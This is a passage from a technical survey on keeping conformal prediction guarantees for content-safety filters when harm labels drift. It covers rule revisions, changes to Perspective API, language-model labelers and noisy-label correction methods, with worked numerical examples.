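Cauchois and colleagues found that robust prediction sets needed a much smaller increase in size in their image recognition tests. They used new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that other researchers had built by carefully repeating the original procedure. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 88% of the new CIFAR-10 images with a target of 95%, and 80% of the new ImageNet images with a target of 90%. The tests do not show how much of this loss came from the images and how much from the labels. The robust sets covered more and were not much larger. But a set from an image classifier with 10 or 200 possible labels can still be useful after one label is added, while a set from a two-label safety filter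 no longer separates safe from unsafe once it includes both labels.

#### Protecting the unsafe class

An allowance for overall coverage does little for the unsafe class, which a safety team cares about most. The platform could set a separate threshold for that class, but it would need a much larger allowance. In the example, 5% of all labels changed, but half of the comments in the new unsafe class were not in the old one, so the total variation distance between the two classes is 50%. Adding 50 points to a 90% target gives a level above 100%, which means every prediction set must include "unsafe" and the filter can never approve a comment by itself.

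This is because unsafe content is rare. If a revision enlarges the unsafe class by even a ninth, the added comments make up 10% of the new class, which is the entire error rate that a 90% target allows.

#### Separating new inputs from new labels

The incoming comments usually change at the same time as the rules. Ai and Ren consider it wasteful to cover both changes with a single allowance. Their method uses unlabelled data to measure and correct for the change in the comments, and assumes the worst case only for the change in the posterior.

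1. Train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Its odds give the density ratio, which is how much more common each kind of input has become.
2. Weight the calibration scores by that ratio, so that they represent the inputs arriving now.
3. Take the threshold from the weighted scores at the raised level, as Cauchois and colleagues do.

The method reduces to the standard correction for covariate shift when it makes no allowance for posterior drift, and to the method of Cauchois and colleagues when the inputs don't change. Errors in the estimated density ratio reduce coverage somewhat further, and Ai and Ren warn that the ratio is hard to estimate when the inputs have many dimensions, as text does. They offer a second version that is less sensitive to those errors.

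One of their tests used two labels, as a safety filter does, and predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They calibrated on New York and tested on South Dakota, which differs both in its population and in how the other variables relate to income. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the 80% coverage target, and reweighting alone only narrowed the gap. Guarding against a single worst case over inputs and labels together gave coverage far above the target. Their combined method stayed close to 80% for a wide range of allowances and produced smaller prediction sets. In a simulation with numerical outcomes, the single worst-case method often produced infinitely long intervals.

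Ai and Ren limit the drift at each input separately, so the allowance ρ must be large enough for the comment whose posterior changes most. In the census test they measured drift with the KL divergence and tried limits from 0.005 to 0.04. At 0.04, the share of moderators who flag a comment could rise from 2% to about 7%. The vermin comment goes from 2% to 95%, a divergence of about 3.5. The limits they tested therefore allow for slight changes in everyone's odds, but not for a new ban that completely changes how moderators label a few comments.

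When drift is measured in total variation, it is enough for the average drift over incoming comments to stay below the allowance ρ, because coverage is an average. A revision that reverses 5% of labels then needs an allowance of 5%, however large the change is for each affected comment.

### Who decides how much drift to allow

The guarantee holds only if the real drift is no larger than ρ, and someone has to choose ρ. Cauchois and colleagues estimate it from the calibration data. Their procedure cuts the input space into slices along many directions, keeping only slices that hold at least a certain share of the examples (a third in one of their tests). It finds the slices where coverage is worst and raises the threshold until coverage there reaches the target for most directions. The estimate of ρ is the value that corresponds to that threshold. They reason that future data might well differ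 from today's as much as parts of today's data differ from the whole.

That is a sensible guess about new inputs, but each slice keeps its old labels, so the procedure measures only how much coverage varies between kinds of comment under the December rules. Suppose two platforms have identical calibration sets in December, and one bans insults against political parties in January while the other changes nothing. The procedure gives both the same allowance, as would any other method that uses only data from before the change, because those data are identical. Unlabelled comments from after the change do not help either.

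The same problem affects methods that generate their own labels for new data. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on new inputs with labels from the existing classifier. They designed the method for changes that leave the correct label alone, such as noisier images, and they assume the user knows the size of the shift beforehand. A classifier trained under the December rules would label the vermin comment safe, so the new threshold would still reflect those rules.

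Ai and Ren say that this kind of data cannot identify a shift in the posterior, and they suggest three ways to set ρ. A user may know enough about the setting to name a limit. A user with a small labelled sample from the new distribution can use it to estimate an upper bound. Without either, the user can run the method with several values of ρ and see how the sets grow. For a filter with a 90% target, allowances of 2%, 5% and 8% mean calibrating at 92%, 95% and 98%. The platform can then see how much review each allowance would require, but not which allowance is large enough.

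A platform's policy team is better placed than most users of these methods to state a limit on the drift, because it wrote the change. It may know that a new ban concerns only insults against political parties, and that these make up at most 3% of comments. The argument then depends on the 3% figure being right, and it does not cover unplanned drift, such as a contractor replacing its raters.

If the team underestimates the drift, the guarantee weakens gradually. When drift is measured by total variation, coverage can fall below the target by at most the difference between the real drift and the allowance. A platform with a 90% target that allows for 3% drift when 5% of labels change still has at least 88% coverage, but it needs labels made under the new standard to discover that coverage has fallen below 90%.

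## How far safety labels have moved in practice

A platform deciding how much drift to allow for can look at how far labels have moved elsewhere. Measuring this requires items labelled both before and after a change of standard, and few such collections are public. In the available measurements, the share of labels that differed ranges from under 1% to more than half, depending on what changed and which items the researchers chose.

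### A labelling tool that changed without notice

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that has scored texts for toxicity since 2017. Scores run from 0 to 1, and researchers usually call a text toxic when its score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. The model and the threshold together make up the harm standard.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study the service. Eighteen are critiques, and 83 test Perspective as a classifier. The other 140 use its scores as the measurement: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data.

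Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which made sense because slurs and coded insults change. But it published no version numbers or changelog. It announced some updates in an online group and warned that it could not announce them all, so researchers could not tell which version had produced an old score.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue a text in a toxic way. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same openings again in February 2023, and the number above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so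 just over a tenth of the labels changed. (The paper gives the fall in toxic openings as 49%, but its counts give 46%.)

The share would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic. The dataset draws its sentences evenly from four ranges of the toxicity score, so it contains far more toxic and borderline text than most websites do.

This drift loosened the standard, so a filter calibrated on the 2020 labels would now flag too much. The openings that changed from toxic to non-toxic make up about 12% of the new non-toxic class. If the filter covered 90% of the rest of that class but gave 90% of the openings that changed the set {unsafe}, safe-class coverage would fall from 90% to about 81%.

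The order of the openings also changed, though perhaps only slightly. Each of the 232 that became toxic used to score lower than each of the 10,000 that became non-toxic, and now scores higher, so the new scores cannot be an increasing function of the old ones. But the 232 are so few that order-preserving drift could still describe nearly all of the dataset. We cannot tell from the counts whether openings that stayed on the same side of 0.5 changed order relative to each other.

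Some of the changes happened quickly. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of a method for making language models less toxic that had been published only months earlier, and the method's main toxicity figure dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw explaining the drop. Rescoring also changed the ranking of language models in a public benchmark.

### Replacing the tool with a language model

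Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* rules out direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. After the closure, researchers can compare a new labeler with Perspective only on texts that already have Perspective scores.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tests how language models label 1.25 million news comments from Civil Comments. Crowd raters had read each comment by itself and chosen between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". The paper counts the first two answers as votes for "toxic" and applies the usual threshold of one-half to their share. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 then answered the same question with the same definitions.

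The crowd called 7.6% of the comments toxic, and Haiku called 22.3% toxic. Their labels differed on about 20% of the comments, more than the 14.7-point gap between those rates, because Haiku also missed 35% of the comments that the crowd had called toxic. The share flagged as toxic depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% of a smaller sample, and the open model Qwen2.5-7B flagged 57% of all the comments.

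Much of Haiku's extra flagging comes from second-person words such as "you" and "your". Among comments that the crowd called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no such words and 51% of those with four or more. A single crowd rater, judged against the other raters, flagged 6% and 10%. To test whether the words themselves matter, Yue replaced them with third-person ones and had Haiku label both versions. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". In non-toxic comments with three second-person words, the replacement lowered Haiku's flag rate by 13 percentage points.

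Yue found the same pattern among comments that no rater had marked as toxic, insulting or otherwise abusive, where flag rates rose from 8% to 43%. Crowd raters may have missed rudeness that Haiku detected in some of these comments, but it is hard to believe that they missed it in 43% of them.

#### Moving the cut-off does not fix it

A higher cut-off would solve the problem if Haiku ranked the comments as the crowd does and was only stricter. Yue tested this by having Haiku score a sample of 60,668 comments on a scale of 0 to 100 and flagging only the highest-scoring 7.5%, the same share that the crowd flagged. Haiku caught 37% of the comments that the crowd called toxic. Noise in the crowd's labels explains some of the misses, but a single crowd rater caught 60% while flagging 10% of comments.

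Even when Haiku flagged comments at the same rate as the crowd, it flagged non-toxic comments with four or more second-person words about five times as often as those with none. So changing the labeler changed how the comments ranked, and methods that assume drift preserves the ranking would not be justified here.

Haiku's habit of treating direct address as toxic creates a false trend, because replies deep in a discussion contain more second-person words than comments at the top. Under Haiku's labels, toxicity rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, whereas under the crowd's labels it falls by 0.12 points. Prompting did not solve the problem either. When Yue told Haiku that addressing someone directly is not toxic by itself, the gap between the two trends grew by 0.26 points.

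The size of the effect depends on the kind of text. Yue asked Haiku about abuse, hate speech or personal attacks in comments from Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages. Haiku flagged harmless comments containing "you" 3 to 8 percentage points more often than other harmless comments. In conversations between people and chatbots, second-person words made no difference on average. The 20% figure for news comments is therefore a poor guide to how a filter would perform on chatbot conversations.

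### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

A common remedy for an unreliable labeler is to measure its error rates on a sample and adjust for them. The textbook adjustment divides the measured trend by the difference between the share of toxic comments the labeler flags and the share of non-toxic comments it flags. For Haiku that difference is 0.651 − 0.188 = 0.463, so the adjusted trend is 0.93 / 0.463, or about 2 points per level, which is even further from the slight fall in the crowd's labels. The adjustment assumes that errors are equally likely everywhere, but Haiku makes more of them in deep replies.

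Yue's alternative, called Threadsafe, uses the model's labels to decide which comments people should label:

1. Score every comment with the language model and a few cheap classifiers.
2. Have people label a pilot sample with a tenth of the budget. Fit a model that predicts the human label from the scores and the comment's place in the discussion.
3. Spend the rest of the budget in four waves and refit the model as the labels arrive. A comment is more likely to enter the sample if it has a large influence on the result and if its label is hard to predict.
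4. Add up the predictions for all comments, then correct the total with the errors found in the sample.

Leaving aside the pilot comments, which enter with their human labels, the estimate is

Σ bᵢ pᵢ + Σ_sampled bᵢ (Zᵢ − pᵢ) / πᵢ

where bᵢ is the weight of comment i in the quantity of interest, pᵢ is its predicted probability of being toxic, Zᵢ is its human label (1 for toxic and 0 otherwise), and πᵢ is its probability of entering the sample.

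Counting toxic comments is the simplest case, because every weight is 1. Suppose the predictions for 10,000 comments add up to 900, and people label a random 500 of them, so each comment's chance of being labeled, πᵢ, is 1/20. The predictions for those 500 add up to 48, but people call only 41 of them toxic. The correction is (41 − 48) × 20 = −140, and the estimate is 760. The human labels alone would have given 41 × 20 = 820. If the predictions are informative, 820 is probably too high, because the predictions for an average sample of 500 would add up to 45, not 48.

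Because the sampling probabilities are known, the prediction errors cancel on average, so even bad predictions only make the estimate less precise. In simulations with 1,000 to 8,000 human labels, Yue's 95% intervals contained the true value 94.9% of the time. About 1,000 labels were enough to rule out Haiku's rising trend, but even 8,000 were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no trend.

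The method corrects totals and averages, so it can't identify which individual comments are unsafe, and its output can't replace a relabelled calibration set. But coverage is an average, and a filter's prediction sets are known and only the new labels are missing, so the same formula should also be able to estimate coverage under the new standard. Yue tested the method on trends in conversations, not on coverage. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so the people who provide them must already be applying the new rules.

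### Rewritten rules

Hartmann and colleagues note that platforms have loosened their content rules since 2024. Meta announced one such change in January 2025 in *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes*, which *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) cites. No public study appears to have had people label the same posts under both Meta's old and new rules. The closest substitute is Karg's comparison of successive platform rules, in which an AI model does all the judging. No one seems to have published labels for the same prompts under two versions of a single AI developer's policy either.

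A dataset from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 50,000 public posts about conflict between men and women, a subject where hostility is often implicit. Twenty expert moderators labeled each post as safe, low risk, medium risk or high risk, and marked whether any of four exemptions applied. This gave every post one label under the original policy and another under a revised one. The two labels differed for 10,000 posts, or 20%.

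Some of those changes would not affect a two-label filter, because a post can move from medium to low risk and still be unsafe. The 20% is therefore an upper limit on changes between "safe" and "unsafe". It also comes from posts on a single contested subject, which a new exemption is more likely to affect than typical posts. The ranking probably changed too, since an exemption gives different risk levels to posts that used to share one.

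Lu and colleagues used the posts to test a classifier that finds up to 16 similar past posts and classifies each new post by a vote among their labels. When they updated the stored posts' labels to match the revised policy, the classifier's average recall (the share of each class that it identifies correctly) fell only slightly, from 83.9% to 82.8%. A fine-tuned language model's average recall fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. The voting method needs no retraining, but somebody has to relabel the stored posts that the revision affects.

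#### The same conversations under six definitions

Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, compared written rules more directly. They took 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public test set of harmful requests to AI systems, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 label each one under six definitions. Four came from published safety taxonomies, such as the one behind Meta's Llama Guard 3. The fifth was a paragraph they wrote, and the sixth was a long document they call a constitution, which includes rulings on borderline cases. Human annotators labelled the same conversations after reading the constitution.

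For non-violent crime, any two of these seven sets of labels disagreed on between 21% and 59% of conversations. The category can include copyright infringement, drug manufacturing and hacking, and a short definition does not specify which of these belong. The closest pair was GPT-5.4 with the constitution and the people who had read the same constitution, so changing the definition changed more labels than replacing the model with people did. For hate speech, any two sets disagreed on between 0.3% and 2% of conversations. These are yes-or-no labels, so they cannot be used to tell whether the definitions ranked the conversations alike.

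New labelling rules do not always change labels as their writers intended. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases where the majority of human annotators disagreed with the majority of a panel of three language models about a user's intent. In these cases, the annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, or flagged a death threat that had no identifiable target although the rules required one. Berlin and Swanda suspect that annotators cannot keep such long rules in mind and fall back on intuition.

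*Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight current moderation systems on posts that use slurs either as insults or as expressions of pride within the targeted group. Only the systems that take their policy from the prompt could be steered, and explicit definitions changed their justifications more than their decisions. A platform that rewrites its prompt therefore has to check the labels to measure drift, because it can't infer the drift from the size of the edit.

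### Different raters

The rules can also stay the same while the people change, which Zhu and colleagues treat as posterior drift between annotators.

Labels can change substantially when one new annotator joins. In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. If the new annotator had only used a lower cut-off, they would have disagreed with the others on 37% and 42% of items, but the paper's agreement scores imply about 45%. The new annotator therefore also cleared some items that the others had flagged, which means they ranked at least some items differently. This is one person labelling a subject outside AI safety, and a few careless answers could also explain the extra disagreement.

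*BabelSafe* (2026) compared a language model's safety labels with the judgments of ten people per item, who saw the relevant safety rule and decided whether the item broke it. Across 13 language settings, their individual answers matched the model's label 81.6% of the time. Agreement was 88.1% for simple queries and 72.6% for responses that the researchers had written to be close to the boundary. We would expect this gap if people rank the items similarly and disagree mostly about where to draw the line, but also if they were guessing on hard cases.

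Switching between language models changes labels too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared pairs of models on BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and found that every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of items. The paper estimates that 3,000 to 6,000 labels could change if different people relabelled the data. It extrapolates this from the models' disagreement, based on earlier findings that people disagree more than models do, but nobody relabelled the items to check. The disagreement rates do not show whether the models ranked the items differently.

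Toxicity labels can depend more on what raters see than on who the raters are. Other researchers asked new raters to judge 9,903 replies from Civil Comments with the preceding comment in view. Yue reports that the original raters had called 7.2% of these replies toxic, while the new raters called only 1.2% toxic. At least 6% of the labels changed, and the toxic class shrank by five sixths. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the added context from that of the new raters, but such a large drop is hard to attribute to the raters alone.

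### Separating drift from ordinary disagreement

Some of the differences above are ordinary disagreement between raters. A platform can separate this disagreement from drift by also measuring how often raters disagree under each standard.

Suppose one randomly chosen moderator labels a comment under the old standard and another labels it under the new one. They disagree with probability

η_old(1 − η_new) + η_new(1 − η_old)

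Two moderators who both use the same standard disagree with probability 2η(1 − η). Subtracting the average of the two same-standard rates from the cross-standard rate leaves exactly

(η_new − η_old)²

Suppose two moderators disagree on 18% of comments when they apply different standards, 12% when both apply the old one, and 10% when both apply the new one. The average squared drift is 18% minus the average of the two within-standard rates, 11%, which gives 7%. If the revision reversed the labels of some comments and left the rest alone, it reversed 7% of comments. If it instead changed many posteriors a little, the average absolute change, which limits the loss of coverage, is more than 7% but at most 18%.

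The published studies do not supply all three rates for the same items, but several include some measure of disagreement under unchanged rules.

| Change | Labels that differ | Disagreement under unchanged rules | Did the ranking survive? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining of Perspective, 2020 to 2023 | 11% | Results for recently scored models did not move | Not entirely | Pozzobon and colleagues |
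| Claude Haiku in place of a crowd | 20% | 2.4% for Haiku run twice, 9% for one rater against the others | No | Yue |
| New exemptions in a platform's rules | 20% | At most 5% in double-blind checks | Probably not | Lu and colleagues |
| A different definition of non-violent crime | 21% to 59% | 20% for two people, 6% for two models | Unknown | Berlin and Swanda |
| A different definition of hate speech | 0.3% to 2% | 1.5% for two people, 0.9% for two models | Unknown | Berlin and Swanda |

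The rates in the last two rows come from groups of three labelers who all read the constitution and judged only the user's intent. Their labels were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations about non-violent crime. When three yes-or-no labels are not unanimous, two of the three pairs of labelers disagree, so the disagreement rate for a pair is two thirds of 30.1%, or 20%.

Ordinary disagreement cannot explain the change from crowd to Haiku labels or the effect of the exemptions. For non-violent crime, whether it can explain the difference between definitions depends on who does the labeling. Most of that difference is real when a language model labels, but when people do, their existing disagreements could hide the effect of a modest change in definition.

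For hate speech, labels based on two different definitions disagreed about as much as labels from two people who had read the same definition. This may be weak evidence that the definitions are similar, because HarmBench has no hate speech category and few of its conversations may come close to qualifying.

Disagreement rates are also lower in ordinary traffic, where most conversations are harmless under any definition. Berlin and Swanda repeated their comparison on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and weighted the results to match normal traffic. With the constitution, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 conversations in 1,000. Tonneau and colleagues found that about the same proportion of tweets were hateful. When unsafe items are that rare, models can disagree on as many items as the whole unsafe class contains.

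## Treating old labels as noisy versions of new ones

A platform that replaces hurried crowd workers with trained moderators may treat the old labels as the new ones with occasional random errors. If it knows how often the errors occur, it can calculate coverage under the new standard without relabelling its calibration set.

### Two error rates

As before, a is the rate at which the old standard misses comments that are unsafe under the new one, and b is the rate at which it wrongly flags comments that are safe under the new one. The usual noise model treats both rates as constants, so the chance of an error can depend on the correct label but not on anything else about the comment. The old posterior is then b + (1 − a − b) × η_new(x), which increases with η_new(x) as long as a + b is below 1, so this model is a special case of Scott's increasing-function assumption.

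Let π be the share of comments that are unsafe under the new standard, A the unsafe-class coverage under that standard, and B the share of safe comments whose sets contain "unsafe". The platform knows none of these. It can count T, the share of all comments whose sets contain "unsafe", and J, the share that also have the old label "unsafe":

T = πA + (1 − π)B

J = (1 − a)πA + b(1 − π)B

Subtracting b × T from J removes B and leaves (1 − a − b)πA. If ρ is the share of comments with the old label "unsafe", the same subtraction over all comments gives ρ − b = (1 − a − b)π. Dividing one by the other gives

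A = (J − bT) / (ρ − b)

The miss rate a cancels because random misses shrink the old unsafe class without changing what its members are like, whereas wrong flags add safe comments to it. The formula for safe-class coverage is the same with the labels swapped, and only a matters there.

Suppose trained moderators would call 1,000 of 10,000 comments unsafe. The crowd missed 20% of those and wrongly flagged 2% of the other 9,000, so the old labels mark 980 comments "unsafe". The filter's sets contain "unsafe" for 1,800 comments, 738 of which the crowd had flagged. On the crowd's labels, unsafe-class coverage is therefore 738/980, or 75%. To correct for the crowd's errors, we subtract 2% of the 1,800 comments from the numerator and 2% of all 10,000 from the denominator, which gives (738 − 36) / (980 − 200) = 90%.

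The correction becomes very sensitive to errors in b when unsafe content is rare, because ρ − b is then a small difference between two similar numbers. Tonneau and colleagues estimated a rate of 0.29% for hateful tweets. Suppose that, at this rate, a filter has 90% coverage in each class, and a crowd misses 20% of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The formula returns the correct 90% if b is set to its true value of 1%, but it returns 66% if b is set to 0.9% and an impossible 152% if b is set to 1.1%.

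### When noisy calibration still gives valid sets

In the crowd example, the old labels understated coverage. A platform that raised its threshold until it covered 90% of the crowd's unsafe labels would have made its sets larger than necessary, but still valid. This is typical because wrong labels usually have high scores, which raise the threshold.

*Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (Einbinder, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) shows that calibrating on noisy labels gives valid coverage of the correct ones if, at every threshold, at least as many correct labels as noisy ones score below it. For classification, this holds if the noise moves every label's probability towards an even split without changing the labels' ranking, and the prediction sets contain the most likely labels. With two labels, the condition on the noise is that the old label's posterior lies between the new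 label's posterior and one half.

Equal error rates below one half satisfy this condition because they shrink every posterior's distance from one half by the same factor. Unequal rates can violate it. For example, if the crowd misses 40% of unsafe comments and never flags a safe one, a comment with a new posterior of 0.70 has an old posterior of 0.42, which is below one half.

The main test used CIFAR-10H, a collection of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. The prediction sets were calibrated on one person's label per image, and coverage was measured against the majority vote. The two labels differed on about 5% of images. With a 90% target, coverage rose to about 93%, and the prediction sets grew. For one photograph of a cat, the set went from {cat} to {cat, dog}.

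In a simulation with ten classes and 5% wrong labels, coverage rose to about 94% when the errors were spread evenly, but fell below the 90% target when members of the rarest class were mislabelled as the most common one. Einbinder and colleagues compare this to a medical dataset where annotators mark rare abnormal cases as normal. A platform that tightens its rules has the same problem, since some members of a rare unsafe class are labelled safe in its old data.

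The first version of *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) called correcting for label noise unnecessary except in pathological cases. The abstract of the 2024 version limits this claim to noise that makes labels more variable. Both versions also prove that, for any noise that changes the label distribution, there is some score for which calibrating on noisy labels gives lower coverage than calibrating on clean ones.

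### Correcting the threshold

Sets that are too large cost a platform moderator time, so several groups have tried to remove the excess. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, start from what they call the coverage inflation factor, the gap between a class's coverage under correct labels and under noisy ones. With two labels and constant error rates, the factor for the unsafe class reduces to

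inflation = w_u / (1 − w_u − w_s) × (c_u − c_s)

Here w_u is the share of old "unsafe" labels that are wrong, and w_s is the share of old "safe" labels that are wrong. Among comments with the old label "unsafe", c_u is the share whose prediction sets contain "unsafe", and c_s is the same share among comments with the old label "safe". In the crowd example this is 0.184 / 0.794 × (0.753 − 0.118), or 14.7 points, the difference between 75.3% and 90%.

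Their method then works as follows:

1. Estimate the error rates, for example from a small sample with correct labels.
2. For each possible threshold, compute coverage on the noisy labels and add the estimated inflation.
3. Take the lowest threshold at which the sum reaches the target plus a margin for sampling error.

On CIFAR-10H, Sesia and colleagues used between 500 and 9,500 calibration images and a 90% target for overall coverage. The ordinary method exceeded the target at every size. The corrected method stayed valid, and its prediction sets shrank as the calibration set grew. The correction worked even though they assumed that every wrong label was equally likely, when people actually confuse some classes, such as cats and dogs, more often than others.

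The margin in step 3 depends on the size of the smallest class, which is a serious limitation when that class is the unsafe one. *Noise-Adaptive Conformal Classification with Marginal Coverage* (Bortolotti, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by guaranteeing only overall coverage. For the simplest kind of noise, its margin is at most √(1.57/n), however rare the smallest class is. With 10,000 calibration labels, that is about 1.3 percentage points.

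One of the datasets Bortolotti and colleagues used resembles a revised harm standard. BigEarthNet contains satellite images with land-cover labels, many of which other researchers later corrected using an updated database. Bortolotti and colleagues calibrated on the original labels and tested on the corrected ones. Their method reached valid coverage with slightly smaller sets than the ordinary method, and both averaged between 1.3 and 1.4 labels. The rarest of the six classes made up about 0.1% of images, and the researchers considered a guarantee for each class, which a safety team would need, completely impractical on this dataset.

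Later work mostly keeps the assumption of known error rates. In *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) it is true by design, because users randomise their own labels before sharing them. If a label is replaced by a random one of K labels with probability β, then

coverage = (coverage on noisy labels − β × average set size / K) / (1 − β)

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) corrects the scores for the same kind of noise, which also requires β or an estimate of it.

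Overestimating the noise is more dangerous than underestimating it. In simulations with numerical outcomes, *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) found that assuming too little noise left intervals too wide, while assuming too much made them too narrow. Similarly, in the hateful-tweet calculation, setting b too low made the filter look worse than it was, and setting it too high made it look better.

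*Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* (2026) instead repairs the labels before calibration. On CIFAR-10H, this cut the share of wrong labels from 4.6% to below 0.9%. Prediction sets became smaller at all four calibration sizes tested. This kind of cleaning can find labels that look out of place under the old standard, but not labels that a new rule has made wrong.

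### Keeping the raters' votes

All these methods assume that each comment has one correct label and that disagreement is error. Stutz and colleagues reject that assumption for cases where experts would still disagree after more annotation. Their Monte Carlo conformal prediction keeps the votes:

1. Turn each item's votes into probabilities. If 30% of moderators flagged a comment, it is "unsafe" with probability 0.30.
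2. Draw one or more labels for each calibration item from those probabilities.
3. Calibrate on the drawn labels.

With one label drawn per item, the usual guarantee of 1 − α holds, but the threshold depends heavily on chance. Drawing several labels per item makes the threshold more stable, but the copies of an item are no longer exchangeable with a new item, so the proven guarantee drops to 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target. In experiments, average coverage still stayed close to 1 − α, and setting aside part of the calibration data recovers almost the full guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the full 1 − α guarantee with several draws by replacing p-values with e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged.

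In the dermatology study by Stutz and colleagues, this procedure closed the 10% shortfall that came from calibrating on voted diagnoses and testing against the range of opinions. Disagreement raised coverage in the CIFAR-10H experiment because Einbinder and colleagues did the reverse, calibrating on individual opinions and testing on the majority vote, which is less variable. If 30% of moderators flag a comment, for example, its majority label is "safe". The set {safe} then always covers the voted label, but it covers a randomly chosen moderator's label only 70% of the time.

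A platform that stores raters' votes can also change how it combines them. If it lowers the threshold for calling a comment toxic from half of raters to a third, it can recompute every calibration label and recalibrate without collecting new votes. But the votes only record what raters thought under the rules they were given.

### A new harm category breaks the correction

The assumption that error rates are constant fails when the rules are rewritten. In the earlier example of a tighter standard, 500 of 10,000 comments were unsafe and the filter covered 90% of each class. A new ban then made another 500 comments unsafe, and the filter marked only 10% of those as unsafe.

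If we treat the old labels as noisy versions of the new ones, their miss rate a is 50%, because they mark 500 of the 1,000 unsafe comments as safe. They mark no safe comments as unsafe, so b is 0. The formulas give the wrong coverage even though both rates are exactly right.

| | Measured on old labels | Predicted with a = 50%, b = 0 | Actual, new standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe-class coverage | 90% | 90% | 50% |
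| Safe-class coverage | 90% | 94.4% | 90% |
| Overall coverage | 90% | 94% | 86% |

The 500 missed comments are all insults against political parties, which the filter was never trained to flag, but the noise model treats them as a random half of the unsafe class. It therefore predicts that the filter will catch 90% of them, as it does with the other half. Errors in the language-model labels that Yue studied were also concentrated in one kind of comment, those that address someone as "you".

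Applying the correction would make coverage worse. If the target is 90% overall coverage and the method predicts 94%, it will lower the threshold and remove labels from some sets, so actual coverage can only fall from 86%.

The inflation formula explains why the model does not predict a drop in coverage. When a + b is below 1, the factor is negative only if the filter includes "unsafe" less often for comments previously labeled "unsafe" than for those previously labeled "safe". For any filter that works at all on the old labels, the model therefore predicts that unsafe-class coverage under the new standard is at least as high as measured, so it cannot represent a rule change that lowers this coverage.

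Using separate error rates for each kind of content does not solve the problem either. Among insults against political parties, the old standard labelled every comment safe, so a is 100% and 1 − a − b is zero. The methods of Sesia and colleagues and of Bortolotti and colleagues both require error rates that can be inverted, so neither covers this case. When every comment in a category has the same old label, the labels contain no information about which comments the new standard bans.

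A platform can test the assumption if it has new labels for a sample of comments. Among comments that are unsafe under the new standard, the old labels should miss about the same share whatever set the filter gave. The assumption fails in the example, where the old labels miss 10% of these comments when the set is {unsafe} and 90% when it is {safe}.

### Where constant error rates are reasonable

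The model suits errors that have little to do with the text. If raters click at random on 6% of comments, choosing each label half the time, then a and b are both 3% for every comment. Data-entry mistakes and deliberate randomisation for privacy are similar. Ordinary misjudgments fit less well because people make more of them on ambiguous items. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may hold only approximately in real data, but their method still reached its target on CIFAR-10H and BigEarthNet. In both datasets, however, the labels answered the same question and differed only in quality.

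A slightly stricter cut-off can also be close enough. When a revision only adds comments to the unsafe class, the formula overstates unsafe-class coverage by

λ × (c − m)

where, as before, λ is the share of the new unsafe class that the revision added, c is the old unsafe-class coverage, and m is the share of the added comments whose sets contain "unsafe". Suppose the stricter cut-off adds 50 comments to the 500 that were already unsafe. They lie just below the old boundary and resemble borderline comments that the filter already flags, so their sets contain "unsafe" 70% of the time. Actual coverage is 88.2%, and the formula's 90% is less than two points too high. If the 50 comments instead come from a new category of which the filter catches only 10%, actual coverage is 82.7%.

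## Restoring coverage when the ranking of harms is preserved

When the error rates between two standards are constant, the standards disagree about some labels but still rank comments in the same order. Wang and Qiao assume only this shared ranking, but their method needs a small sample of comments labelled under the new standard, which it pools with the old calibration labels. It then weights each pooled comment by how typical it is of its class under the new standard. The weighting comes from an earlier method for covariate shift.

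### Weighted conformal prediction

Suppose a platform keeps its rules, but an election doubles the number of political comments while everything else stays the same. The calibration set now contains too few political comments. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for this by counting each of them twice. In general, the weight of a text x is the density ratio

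w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

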